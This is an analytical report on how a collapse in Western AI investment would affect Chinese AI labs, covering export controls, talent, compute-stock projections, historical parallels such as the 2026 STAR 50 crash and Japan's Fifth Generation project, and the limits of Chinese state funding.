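**Surplus chips and data centres.** Bankrupt cloud companies would have thousands of chips to sell, but American law would keep most of them from Chinese buyers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that under the January rule on Nvidia's H200, exporters must certify that there is enough supply for American customers. They could easily do that during a glut, but the rule's cap on sales to China depends on American sales, so it could tighten if American customers bought fewer chips. Beijing is also holding back imports of H200s, and newer Nvidia chips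 remain off limits.

Cheap data centres in Southeast Asia would be more useful, since Chinese demand drove much of the construction there, but the November rule on renting chips abroad now mostly blocks that route. The effect on smuggling is harder to predict, though creditors selling a failed company's equipment might check buyers less carefully. If 1% of the computing power that American companies owned in June reached China this way, it would add about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 8%, to the Chinese stock.

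Chinese labs could benefit a lot if a few experienced people returned to China. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and researchers from China make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States, according to Qian. But most of them stay. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

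Qian estimates that pay at leading Chinese labs is roughly an eighth of the American level. If American pay halved, Chinese labs would still offer only a quarter as much, along with fewer chips for experiments. The failure of a major American lab could make recruiting easier for them by putting hundreds of researchers on the job market at once, though other American companies would also compete for those researchers.

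**New American restrictions.** A crash could make Washington more protective of its remaining lead. Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks the US might respond with new export controls on advanced chips. Washington has mostly tightened the rules even in good times. It introduced controls in October 2022, extended them in October 2023 and added the rule on rented chips this November, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026).

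The exceptions show that policy can also move the other way. The Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before it took effect. According to Crowell & Moring, this left it unclear whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, and the government settled the question only a year later. In a slump, Nvidia would want Chinese sales more than it does now. But Huang is under scrutiny after advanced chips ended up in China, which weakens his case in Congress.

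Restrictions could do more harm than the other channels because Chinese labs lack computing power more than anything else and rent a large part of it abroad.

### Three views of who would suffer most

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (December 2025) argues that China is better insulated from a downturn and could come out ahead. China's AI sector is funded by state investment, subsidies and private capital, and its developers concentrate on practical uses and cheap open models. If American companies raised prices and retreated to wealthy customers and defence contracts, Chinese companies could take over the markets they left, especially in poorer countries. China has already done this with mobile phones, solar power and electric cars. Customers who build their systems around Chinese models would then find it expensive to switch.

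The argument depends partly on the claim that large language models were reaching a performance plateau. That claim is now out of date, because American labs released much stronger models in 2026.

The effect of a crash would depend on why investors left. If they left because models had stopped improving, a cheap Chinese model would soon be about as good as an expensive American one. If they left because of debt and interest rates, American labs would still have the better product, and Chinese labs would mainly win customers who don't need the best. The description of Chinese labs is also out of date, now that Moonshot makes models as large as K3.

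Pranoy Jainendran makes a more dramatic version of the same argument in a commentary for ORF Middle East, the regional branch of an Indian think tank. He expects the United States to suffer most from a crash and China to become the leading technological power. He thinks America has bet too heavily on ever larger models that don't truly reason, while China has spread its money across several technologies. Progress in 2026 weakens this argument in the same way.

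Utkarsha Mahajan, a doctoral student at Symbiosis International University in India, argues instead that China is insulated in finance but exposed in chips, while the United States is the reverse. In an August 2026 guest essay for the Indian magazine The Week, she writes that money from state banks and industrial policy comes with less pressure for returns than venture capital. But a bust could leave the chip industry with fewer, larger and more cautious suppliers, making it harder for China to get around its shortages. She expects the American government to keep buying AI for its armed forces even if share prices fall.

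Mahajan is probably right about chips, though American law matters more than suppliers' caution, because suppliers would badly want customers in a slump. Her account of Chinese finance is too generous, because state funds also use redemption clauses to demand their money back.

A third view is that Chinese labs depend on the same investor mood as American ones. Logan Wright of Rhodium Group has said China's frontier labs will need a strong stock market. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told CNA that investors in China, like those elsewhere, are asking whether demand for AI can turn into profits while capital spending keeps climbing. The CSIS article adds that Chinese industrial policy holds down companies' valuations by encouraging many firms to compete for support, and that access to American capital markets partly makes up for this. Most of the analysts CNA interviewed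 still doubted that falling share prices would derail Beijing's plans.

The investor-mood view fits DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax best, because they pay for compute by selling shares. Mahajan's view fits Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance better. They can borrow from Chinese banks and earn most of their income in China, but that money doesn't get them enough advanced chips.

### What happens to the gap if American spending halves

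Chinese companies are spending about 17% as much on data centres as American ones in 2026. If American spending falls by a fraction a and Chinese spending by a fraction c, the new ratio is

17.4% × (1 − c) / (1 − a).

China therefore gains ground whenever its spending falls by a smaller percentage than America's. If both halve, nothing changes.

| Illustrative case | United States | China | China as a share of the US |
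|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 estimates | $800 billion | $139 billion | 17% |
| American spending stops growing, China meets Rhodium's 2027 forecast | $800 billion | $193 billion | 24% |
| American spending halves, China's holds | $400 billion | $139 billion | 35% |
| American spending halves, China's falls by a third | $400 billion | $93 billion | 23% |
| Both halve | $400 billion | $70 billion | 17% |

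A dollar of capital spending may also buy less computing power in China, because Nvidia chips are marked up there and domestic chips perform worse.

Annual spending is also a poor measure of how many chips companies already have. Suppose American companies spend $400 billion a year from June 2026, the date of Epoch's estimates of existing chips. Suppose also that companies in both countries pay $80,000 for each new H100-equivalent, including the building, which is about what Huawei's Horinger data centre cost per H100-equivalent, and that existing chips wear out evenly over five years. American companies would then add 5 million H100-equivalents a year and lose 4 million, while Chinese companies would add about 1.7 million and lose about half a million.

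| Time after June 2026 | American stock | Chinese stock if spending holds | American lead | Chinese stock if spending falls by a third | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 million | 2.6 million | 7.7 times | 2.6 million | 7.7 times |
| 2 years | 22 million | 5.0 million | 4.4 times | 3.9 million | 5.7 times |
| 5 years | 25 million | 8.7 million | 2.9 times | 5.8 million | 4.3 times |

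So even if American spending halved and Chinese spending didn't fall, American companies would still have nearly three times as much computing power in 2031. The real lead would probably be larger. American buyers can order Nvidia's newest chips without a markup, and they have added many since June. Chinese companies might not find 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year to buy. Epoch's estimates suggest they added about 0.7 million in the first half of 2026, before the new rule on rented chips and Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments.

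Cloud companies own most of those chips and rent them to many kinds of customers, so American labs would not necessarily get to use them all. But if demand fell, the owners would have to cut their prices, and an American lab that still had money could get more computing power per dollar than it does today. Export rules would keep most Chinese labs from renting the chips.

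## What happened when investors withdrew in the past?

Investors and governments have pulled money out of AI and similar industries before. Foreign venture capitalists left China, mostly after 2021, and Chinese technology shares crashed in the second half of 2026. China's government cut its subsidies for electric cars starting in 2018, and about four-fifths of the companies making them closed. In the 1980s, Japan's government kept paying for an ambitious computer project while private investment in AI collapsed. None of these cases closely matches a Western investment downturn, but each can help test part of the argument that Chinese labs could get through one.

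### Foreign venture capital leaves China

Foreign firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs funded the first generation of Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Wang reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Dollar funds, which raise most of their money abroad, accounted for nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025.

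The 2018 figure makes the fall look longer and steadier than it was. The *H1 2023 Greater China Venture Report* (Stanford, Navas and colleagues, 2023) gives yearly totals for mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The last column divides one total by the other, so it differs by a few points from the report's percentages.

| Year | All venture deals | Deals with a foreign investor | Foreign-involved share |
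|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $64.8 billion | $25.0 billion | 39% |
| 2018 | $123.5 billion | $65.7 billion | 53% |
| 2019 | $76.3 billion | $35.9 billion | 47% |
| 2020 | $93.6 billion | $37.5 billion | 40% |
| 2021 | $142.9 billion | $54.9 billion | 38% |
| 2022 | $77.8 billion | $17.4 billion | 22% |
| First half of 2023 | $26.7 billion | $4.4 billion | 16% |

The usual share was about 40%. Most of the withdrawal happened in 2022, when the value of deals with a foreign investor fell by 68%. Deals among Chinese investors alone also fell that year, by 31%. The totals count a deal's full value even if a foreign investor supplied only a small part of it. Foreign investors never took part in more than about a sixth of deals, but they joined many of the largest.

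Stanford and colleagues blame the withdrawal on Beijing's crackdown on technology companies, limits on foreign listings, a weak economy and tension with Washington. President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI in August 2023, after most of the money had gone. The order did not take effect until January 2025, but it made investors unlikely to return. Rounds that included American venture firms were worth $3.93 billion in 2023, less than half the previous year's total, according to S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024). By early 2025, American investors supplied less than 2% of Chinese start-up funding, compared with more than 20% in 2017 and 2018, according to data in China Innovation Watch.

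The Chinese state helped drive these investors away, then became the main source of new money. Wang reports that state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new capital venture funds raised in 2024. Valerie Kor of the data company Preqin said Chinese technology companies and state-backed funds had "stepped in to fill the gap".

After investors withdrew, venture investment in Chinese AI fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023 and recovered to only $10 billion to $11 billion a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Tng and George. Young companies lost the most, with early-stage AI deals falling from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025. A few model developers still raised large sums in 2024. Moonshot raised $1 billion, Baichuan $689 million and MiniMax $654 million, together about a fifth of that year's venture investment in Chinese AI.

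Chinese models still improved quickly. On Epoch AI's index, they trailed American models by 14 months in May 2024 and by about five months when Kimi K3 was released in July 2026.

Foreign venture capital had never been very important to Chinese AI. Tng and George find that deals with a foreign investor made up only 9% to 10% of the value of Chinese AI deals at their peak, between 2018 and 2021. The share fell to 3.7% in 2023 and recovered to 7.1% in 2025.

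Total venture capital was also small compared with what the big technology companies spent. Rhodium estimates that Chinese spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 was more than six times that year's venture investment in AI. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu paid for their share with money from shopping, games and advertising, and still had cash left over. Foreign investors had helped to build these companies, so the money they had invested earlier still supported Chinese AI after they left.

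High-Flyer's trading profits explain how DeepSeek managed without venture capital until 2026. They don't explain the progress of Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot, except indirectly, because other labs adopted methods that DeepSeek had paid to develop and then published. Zhipu relied partly on state funds. Big-company profits therefore explain most of the resilience, and High-Flyer explains one very influential case. (Tng and George also list a $700 million DeepSeek deal in August 2025, which doesn't fit other accounts of the 2026 round as its first outside investment.)

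A Western downturn now would be harder for Chinese labs than the earlier withdrawal of foreign investors was. The American boom continued then, so the labs always had better models to learn from. Training was also much cheaper, and the big companies had spare cash, but their free cash flow has since turned negative.

Foreign venture investors have already left, so they can't withdraw again, and Beijing has begun to keep them out. According to Fortune, China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance in late April 2026 not to accept American capital without permission, after Meta bought the Chinese-founded AI company Manus. A downturn is now more likely to reach the labs through share prices.

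### The fall in Chinese technology shares in 2026

The STAR 50 index rose about 75% between April and June 2026. At its peak on 30 June, it traded at more than 80 times the profits analysts expected for the coming year. By mid-October it had fallen nearly 40%, according to The Business Times' *Chinese stocks turn biggest losers as global AI trade stumbles*. The New York Times, as retold by udn, put the loss at 43% between late July and the third week of November.

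Shareholders who bought in June lost a great deal, but the crash mostly reversed gains from the spring, since a 43% fall cancels out a 75% rise. Even after the fall to mid-October, STAR 50 shares traded at more than 40 times expected profits, compared with 21 times for the Nasdaq 100, an index of large American technology companies.

Foreign investors again led part of the withdrawal, taking out an estimated 90 billion yuan ($13.5 billion) through the trading link with Hong Kong in the third quarter after crowding into mainland shares in the second. Traders cited high prices, tax bills and the risk that the United States would ban Chinese equipment from its data centres, according to International Business Times' *China's AI Bubble Has Already Burst as Tech-Heavy STAR50 Index Crashes 40%*. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts for data centres, had each lost about 60%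 of their market value by late October. Part of their problem was the threat to their American sales, which a slump in the United States could also reduce.

Many of the companies were doing well when their shares fell. The memory maker CXMT lost about a quarter of its market value in October, although it had earned 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year after a loss in 2025, according to The Daily Upside. Shares in the robot maker Unitree halved between August and mid-October, although its third-quarter revenue rose 70% from a year earlier.

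Investors had been as eager to fund robotics as language models. Chinese start-ups in robotics and other physical AI raised about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, Wang reports. Some small investors treated official interest as a guarantee. Chen Wensheng, a business owner in Hainan, told Reuters that he had joined the rally partly because state-backed funds owned shares in Unitree, and that he and his friends were now losing money. If many savers feel the same, Beijing will find it harder to steer household savings into the next AI company that lists.

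DeepSeek completed its record second funding round in October, when the STAR 50 was about 40% below its peak. Investors valued the company at least 50% higher than they had in June. This is the best evidence that a leading lab can still raise money after share prices fall, but DeepSeek has more bargaining power than any other lab in China, and state investors supplied a much larger share of the money than in June.

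The big companies did not appear to be retreating either. In September, while shares were falling, Rhodium forecast that Chinese AI capital spending would double in 2026 and rise again in 2027. Alibaba's net income tripled to 64.4 billion yuan in the quarter to September, according to City News Service.

Companies waiting to list are more exposed. In January 2026 Zhipu, MiniMax and two chip designers listed in Hong Kong within eight days and raised a total of $2.4 billion. Mainland listings had raised $37 billion by mid-October, the most in three years. Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong said the crash would stop many companies from listing. Regulators also plan to examine more closely firms that call themselves technology companies but have little technology, according to NDTV Profit's *Shanghai Index, CSI300 Jump 4% To Hit Two-Year High*.

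When a company misses a listing deadline, redemption clauses in its contracts can let investors demand their money back. These investors often want their return within three to five years, but Chinese AI companies that listed or were sold in 2025 had typically taken nearly ten years to do so, according to Tng and George. A long freeze would leave many small companies facing demands they couldn't pay, though few of them train frontier models.

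Regulators responded to the market's fall by letting investors borrow more to buy shares, cutting trading fees and asking the "national team", a group of state-backed funds, to buy shares faster. These steps didn't stop the fall. On 27 November, with the market near a 16-month low, Premier Li Qiang's cabinet called for the national team and Central Huijin, the domestic arm of China's sovereign wealth fund, to play a bigger role, according to The Standard's *China cabinet calls for greater role by 'national team' investors* (2026).

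The STAR 50 rose more than 15% that day, to slightly above its level at the start of the year, according to finanzen.at's *Chinas Tech-Aktien legen nach Stützungszusage kräftig zu* (2026). The rally soon weakened. On 1 December the index was down 4% during trading, according to Eastmoney's *科创50指数跌幅扩大至4%* (2026). On 4 December investors sold AI hardware shares again, according to udn's *亞股黑色星期五！陸A股三大指數集體開高 終場由紅翻綠收跌*.

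When the national team buys shares from other investors, the company that issued them receives no money. Higher prices help the company only if it then sells new shares. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not yet listed, and Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong, so supporting the mainland market would help these labs mainly by making future listings easier.

It is too early to tell whether the downturn has affected models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, less than four months after the market peaked, and had been improving K3 with money and chips it already had. A funding shortage would take time to affect benchmark results because labs have to buy chips with new money and then train models on them. Leonid Mironov of Gavekal Capital said fundraising would become difficult if the weakness lasted more than six months. Six months from the peak is the end of December 2026, so any damage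 to models would probably appear in 2027.

This crash affected Chinese companies much as a Western downturn would, but its causes were only partly foreign. The Nasdaq Composite, the main index of American technology shares, set a record in early October, about three months after the STAR 50 peaked. By late October the Nasdaq had lost about 8%, The Daily Upside reported, while the STAR 50 had lost more than 40%. CNN, quoted in The Week's *Why China's AI bubble is bursting*, thought large effects abroad were unlikely because China limits foreign investment. The same limits should soften the effect of a foreign shock on China, though 90 billion yuan still left in one quarter.

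### Electric cars after the subsidies

The withdrawal from electric vehicles was deliberate. China had subsidised electric cars for about a decade, and the number of companies registered to make them tripled to nearly 500 in two years, according to a 2019 report from Gardner Business Media. Buyers bought just over 1 million electric and plug-in cars in 2018. Analysts thought that even sales of 7 million a year would support only a few dozen companies.

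Companies built many of the early electric cars mainly to collect subsidies. One consultant called them "regulation cars", according to Bloomberg's *China’s Electric Vehicle Bubble Is Starting to Deflate*. Zhidou sold about 100,000 small cars between 2015 and 2017, some with a range of only 100 km.

As the government cut the subsidies, it favored cars with longer ranges. In 2018 it stopped paying for cars with a range under 150 km, and Zhidou's sales soon fell. In 2019 it raised the minimum to 250 km and halved the payment for cars that could travel at least 400 km, to 25,000 yuan, according to The Truth About Cars' *Doing the Math Yields More Bad News for China's Auto Industry* (2019). Companies could keep some support by building longer-range cars, but those whose cars met only the old rules lost all of it.

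Beijing then tried to stop local governments from adding factories. Fortune (2021) reported that the industry had used only 53% of its capacity in 2020, and that regulators planned to bar provinces below a set rate of capacity use from approving new plants. China's AI data centres use even less of their capacity, 30% to 37% on average.

About 400 of the 500 companies closed. Subsidy cuts contributed, but many of the companies failed in a price war that began when Tesla cut its prices in October 2022, according to KTVZ's *A brutal elimination round is reshaping the world’s biggest market*. By late 2023, at least 15 start-ups with the combined capacity to build 10 million cars a year had collapsed or were close to insolvency, according to Just Auto. The figure of 400 overstates how much ability was lost, since some of the registered companies may never have built a car.

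State support didn't always save a company. WM Motor raised money from state-owned banks and Baidu in two of the five largest venture deals in Chinese clean cars since 2018. Its sales fell by a third in 2022, to about 27,500 cars, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2023. But Nio survived after the city of Hefei rescued it, so survival depended partly on whether a local government would pay.

China's electric-car industry came out stronger. The four largest sellers' share of the Chinese market rose from 44% in early 2020 to 60% three years later. In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars, overtaking Tesla, which sold 1.64 million. BYD's exports also passed 1 million for the first time that year. The shakeout is continuing, and analysts cited by Wang expect only 15 of the remaining 129 electric and hybrid brands to be financially viable by 2030.

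Wang thinks the survivors in Chinese AI may become strong exporters too, and there are early signs of this. In February 2026 Chinese models processed more text than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In March Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones on Hugging Face, with about 41% of downloads.

The comparison supports one part of the case for Chinese labs, that an industry can lose most of its companies and still improve as long as the strongest ones survive. Engineers can move to the survivors, and open-weight models remain available after their makers close, unlike WM Motor's batteries.

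Other parts of the comparison don't apply to AI labs. Beijing cut the subsidies while sales were growing fast and kept a tax break for buyers, but it wouldn't control the timing of a Western downturn. Carmakers also received the full price of each car, while a lab may earn nothing from a downloaded model. And Chinese carmakers could buy their most important part, the battery, from strong domestic suppliers. AI labs can't yet do that with advanced chips, so a shakeout would leave the survivors with more customers and staff but not necessarily enough computing power.

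### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project tested whether a government can sustain AI research through a slump. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 to build machines that could reason. American experts feared that Japan would take over computing as it had other industries.

The ministry set up a central research institute in Tokyo, staffed largely by engineers on loan from computer companies. It employed about 100 young engineers and spent 54.15 billion yen ($417 million) over ten years, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). That budget is about $1 billion in today's money, less than a twentieth of what DeepSeek raised in its two rounds.

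The researchers built everything on logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out the answers, whereas an ordinary program lists the steps the computer should take. For example, the facts might be that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Clara's, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If someone asks who Clara's grandparent is, the computer searches the facts, applies the rule and answers "Anna."

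A large program has to try a huge number of such combinations, so the project built special computers. The first ones made one inference at a time, and later parallel machines made many at once. The project's planners hoped that faster inference would lead to computers that understood language and gave expert advice.

In the late 1980s, commercial investment in AI collapsed. Companies found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain, and the market for computers designed to run AI software fell apart in 1987. Japan's government kept funding its Fifth Generation computer project, which ran its full ten years. Some work continued until March 1995, according to *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996).

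Steady funding didn't make Japan the leader. Its Fifth Generation project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japanese computer companies wanted, according to a June 1992 New York Times report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had failed to reach "such grand goals".

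Specialists judged the research itself more favourably. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the project for showing that logic could serve as one framework for designing both machines and software, and for its large gains from parallel computing. Nakamura and Shibuya argue that critics judged it by the wrong standard, because its main aim was basic research for the international community, not a stronger Japanese computer industry. That is a fair defence of the research, but ten years of protected funding produced good papers and trained engineers without producing the best AI.

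The most important of several reasons was that the ministry had chosen one technical direction in 1982 and stayed with it. The choice looked sensible at the time, but ordinary computers became faster and cheaper so quickly that few customers needed special machines for logic. The research that eventually led to today's AI used neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. The Times concluded that Japan's ability to stick with a plan, usually considered a strength, had become a liability. A private investor might have stopped paying sooner or made the researchers change direction.

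The project also had little contact with customers. The companies that lent it engineers didn't need to sell what it made, so nobody lost sales when the technology went in the wrong direction. Its budget was too small to beat a whole industry, especially once other countries responded. In the United States, supporters of the Strategic Computing programme used fear of the Japanese project to win money from Congress, as Gwern recounts. American companies set up a joint research group in Texas. If China pulled ahead during a Western downturn, the US government might react similarly.

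China's current system avoids some of these mistakes. Private founders choose what most leading labs work on, and the labs compete for users and change direction when a rival finds something better. State funds own shares in several of them, so Beijing doesn't depend on a single institute or plan.

The closest Chinese parallel to Japan's special computers may be the effort to move labs onto domestic chips. Training on Huawei hardware delayed an earlier DeepSeek model. If Beijing used its money in a downturn to make more labs train on domestic chips, they might survive but progress more slowly. But guaranteed buyers could also help the chips improve faster, and unlike the Japanese machines, these chips run the same kind of AI that everyone else is building.

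Chinese labs have also been able to learn from American results when a method is out of date. The Fifth Generation researchers could see other people's results too, but their plan gave them little room to act on them. If a downturn stopped American progress, Chinese labs would lose much of that guidance, and it would matter more whether their founders or their state backers chose what to try next.

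## Could the Chinese state replace lost private money, and would it?

Japan could pay for its computer project through a slump because the project was cheap. Chinese AI costs far more than any state AI fund holds. This year, DeepSeek alone has raised more than two and a half times the size of the 60 billion yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund.

The state also has its budget, its telecom companies and most of the banking system, which together could supply far more.

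| State money | Size | Compared with 2026 AI capex (932 billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan in total | 6% |
| Big Fund, phase III | 344 billion yuan in total | 37% |
| Draft national data-centre plan | about 400 billion yuan a year | 43% |
| Central bank quota for cheap technology loans | 1.2 trillion yuan | 129% |
| Science and technology budget, 2025 | 1.24 trillion yuan a year | 133% |
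| New lending by all banks | 15.6 trillion yuan a year | nearly 17 times |

The last three rows cover much more than AI. The science budget (figure from China Banking News) pays for research in every field, so a large transfer to AI labs would take money from other scientists.

### Data centres run by state companies

The state could replace private spending most directly by building data centres itself, and it already plans to. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported in June 2026 that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, with support from bank loans and private capital.

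Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and said the details could change. Some of the 400 billion yuan a year may not be new money, because Rhodium's 932 billion yuan figure already includes the telecom companies' budgets. The plan leaves out spending by Alibaba and Tencent, and it is unclear how the state network would work with their data centres.

A top-level decision in April 2026 put China's national computing network in the same class of infrastructure as water and power grids, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Xinhua also reported that China's AI computing capacity had grown by 177% in the year to June.

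### What the banks could lend

China's central bank makes loans to technology firms cheaper through a scheme called relending. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, who studies Chinese finance at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes the scheme in *China's Economic Grand Strategy*. A bank lends to a company on a government list, then borrows 60% of the amount from the central bank for a year at 1.25%, and can renew that borrowing twice. The central bank raised the scheme's quota to 1.2 trillion yuan in January 2026, enough to support 2 trillion yuan of bank loans.

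The subsidy is small compared with the risk of lending to an AI lab. Suppose a bank lends a lab 100 million yuan and normally pays 2% for its funds (both figures are illustrative). With the subsidy, it pays 1.25% on 60 million and 2% on the other 40 million, saving 450,000 yuan a year. If the lab fails, the bank can lose the full 100 million, because the central bank doesn't share the loss. The saving therefore offsets only about a one-in-220 added chance each year of losing the whole loan.

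Banks had lent 1.5 trillion yuan under the scheme by April 2026, but only 218.8 billion of that counted as technology-innovation loans. A separate guarantee programme does share losses, with public funds taking on up to 80% of the credit risk, but it guarantees at most 30 million yuan per company. In 2025 it helped about 34,400 companies borrow an average of roughly 4 million yuan each, which would do little for a frontier lab.

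Lending to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford. That was about 360 billion more than a year earlier. Growth seems to have slowed from 21% in 2024 to about 11% in 2025, although some big banks were aiming for around 30% in 2026.

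Policy banks, which lend for government purposes, can take a more direct part. Wang notes that the China Development Bank and the finance ministry were the main backers of the first Big Fund.

### Weaker public finances

Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks the government has less and less to spend. In *China’s Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026), he calculates that tax and other ordinary revenue fell to 15.4% of GDP in 2025, compared with about 34% in the average OECD country. The overall government deficit reached 9% of GDP and could approach 10% this year.

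Local governments have lost the most. Their income from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.15 trillion in 2025, and many have large debts, often through companies they created to borrow for them. In 2025 ordinary revenue and land sales together fell by almost 1.1 trillion yuan, more than China's estimated total investment in AI and robotics hardware that year.

Land sales, along with taxes and contributions from state-owned partners, also helped pay for the state's venture funds, which put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade, according to SCCEI. Cities that now earn half as much from land will struggle to repeat that.

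The banks are weaker too. The gap between what they earn on loans and what they pay for funding has fallen by almost half since 2014, to 1.42 percentage points, and their profits have not grown since 2023. The government put 520 billion yuan of new capital into the largest banks in 2025.

Wright finds that China's growth increasingly depends on exports. A Western downturn would also reduce those exports, which would lower tax revenue just as AI companies needed help.

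Wright accepts that China can keep financing larger deficits, mainly by selling bonds to its own banks, but argues that each new commitment now competes with others. Wright also co-wrote Rhodium's study of AI financing, so these two pessimistic accounts are not independent. Liu is more optimistic and thinks the new financial system makes a shortage of domestic money less likely to stop China from trying to develop the technologies it wants.

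### Signs that Beijing would pay

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in the DigiChina collection. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to develop high-performance AI chips and study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. It also wants to explore ways to reach general AI and encourage public bodies to buy computing services. But the chapter on computing power and models contains no spending figures, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes modern five-year plans as high-level guidance.

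Anthropic's Mythos model gave Beijing a more urgent reason to fund AI. Mint reports that some officials compared it to a nuclear weapon for the AI era. According to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, others feared that the United States could use it for cyberattacks and resented that Anthropic denies China access even for ordinary use. A fall in share prices would not remove this motive, because Washington would still have the model.

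Regulators have also made it easier for technology companies to raise money on the stock market. Since June 2025 the STAR Market, Shanghai's technology board, has had a separate tier for promising companies that don't yet make a profit. That helps a lab only while investors want to buy new shares.

Government-backed funds invested heavily in AI in the first half of 2026, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the state would replace lost private money, because private investors were enthusiastic at the same time. China was producing a new private company worth over $1 billion about every five days (Dina, 2026, *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*).

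The years after 2021 are a better guide because private investors were leaving. The state became the main source of new venture capital, but Boullenois and colleagues conclude that it only partly filled the gap. Wang reports that venture fundraising fell in 2024 to its lowest level in almost a decade. DeepSeek's October round suggests that the state might do more for a leading lab. State investors supplied a much larger share of the money than in June, even though technology shares had fallen.

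### Chips before labs

Rhodium Group expects that even a more aggressive state investment programme would concentrate on chips rather than frontier labs. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* also finds that Beijing reserves its heaviest support for semiconductors. The state-backed investment bank CICC described Chinese AI investment in similar terms in January, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026).

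This preference makes sense while private investors are willing to fund labs and American export controls keep chips scarce. If private funding disappeared, the labs would also need help, so Beijing's past choices are not enough to predict what it would do. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina collection that chip development is now an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up. If she is right, more money for labs, or for better use of existing chips, might achieve more.

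Officials are also wary of waste. Wang reports that companies have scrapped more than 100 data-centre projects since 2023, and that the NDRC has tightened approvals and told local governments not to duplicate one another's investments. President Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition. Rescuing every lab would keep the price war going, so a selective rescue would fit official policy better.

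A selective rescue would also be much cheaper. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk argues in *China's Mythos Moment* that funding the leading labs to make AI cheap worldwide would cost far less than China has already spent on cars, solar power and chips. The figures support this for the labs but not for data centres. The four main independent labs raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, about a quarter of the 687 billion yuan in the Big Fund's three phases. One year of AI capital spending, however, exceeds all three phases combined.

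Schneider saw no national strategy of this kind in July. If private money disappeared, Beijing would probably protect a few leading labs, keep building state data centres, and let weaker developers merge or close.

### How patient is "patient capital"?

Cheng Shi, chief economist at the international arm of the state-owned bank ICBC, thinks state finance will help China win the AI race. Cheng argues that markets will underfund AI because it needs large, long-term investment and produces benefits that investors can't capture. China's policy banks, industry funds, guidance funds and stock markets can supply the missing "patient capital", according to China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*.

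The first half of the argument is sound, since even successful labs lose money for years. The second half depends on what the institutions do when a borrower gets into trouble. State venture money is often impatient, with short deadlines and buyback clauses. Central bank funding under the relending scheme lasts at most three years. Even the reform meant to make insurers and pension funds more patient only calls for their supervisors to judge results over three to five years instead of one.

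Chinese banks can be very patient, but mostly not with the kind of companies Cheng's argument depends on. Wright finds that they lend a growing share of a shrinking total to unproductive local governments and state firms to keep them from collapsing. Liu reports that state-owned companies had issued nearly 94% of the outstanding bonds meant for technological innovation at the end of 2024. Regulators opened that market to more private technology companies and venture funds in May 2025, and the central bank now has 200 billion yuan of relending capacity to help share the risk.

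A large state-owned company could count on the state's patience in a slump, but a private lab could do so only if Beijing considered it strategically important. DeepSeek would probably be considered important enough, but a less famous lab would not.

### What a rescue would change inside the labs

A lab that depended on state money would probably have to use more Chinese chips. Under the draft data-centre plan, local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. Switching could slow training, as it once did at DeepSeek. Officials might also ask for more work on practical uses, since much of the Five-Year Plan's AI programme aims to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Liang Wenfeng might still be able to pursue his interest in models that keep learning, but officials would have a say in that decision.

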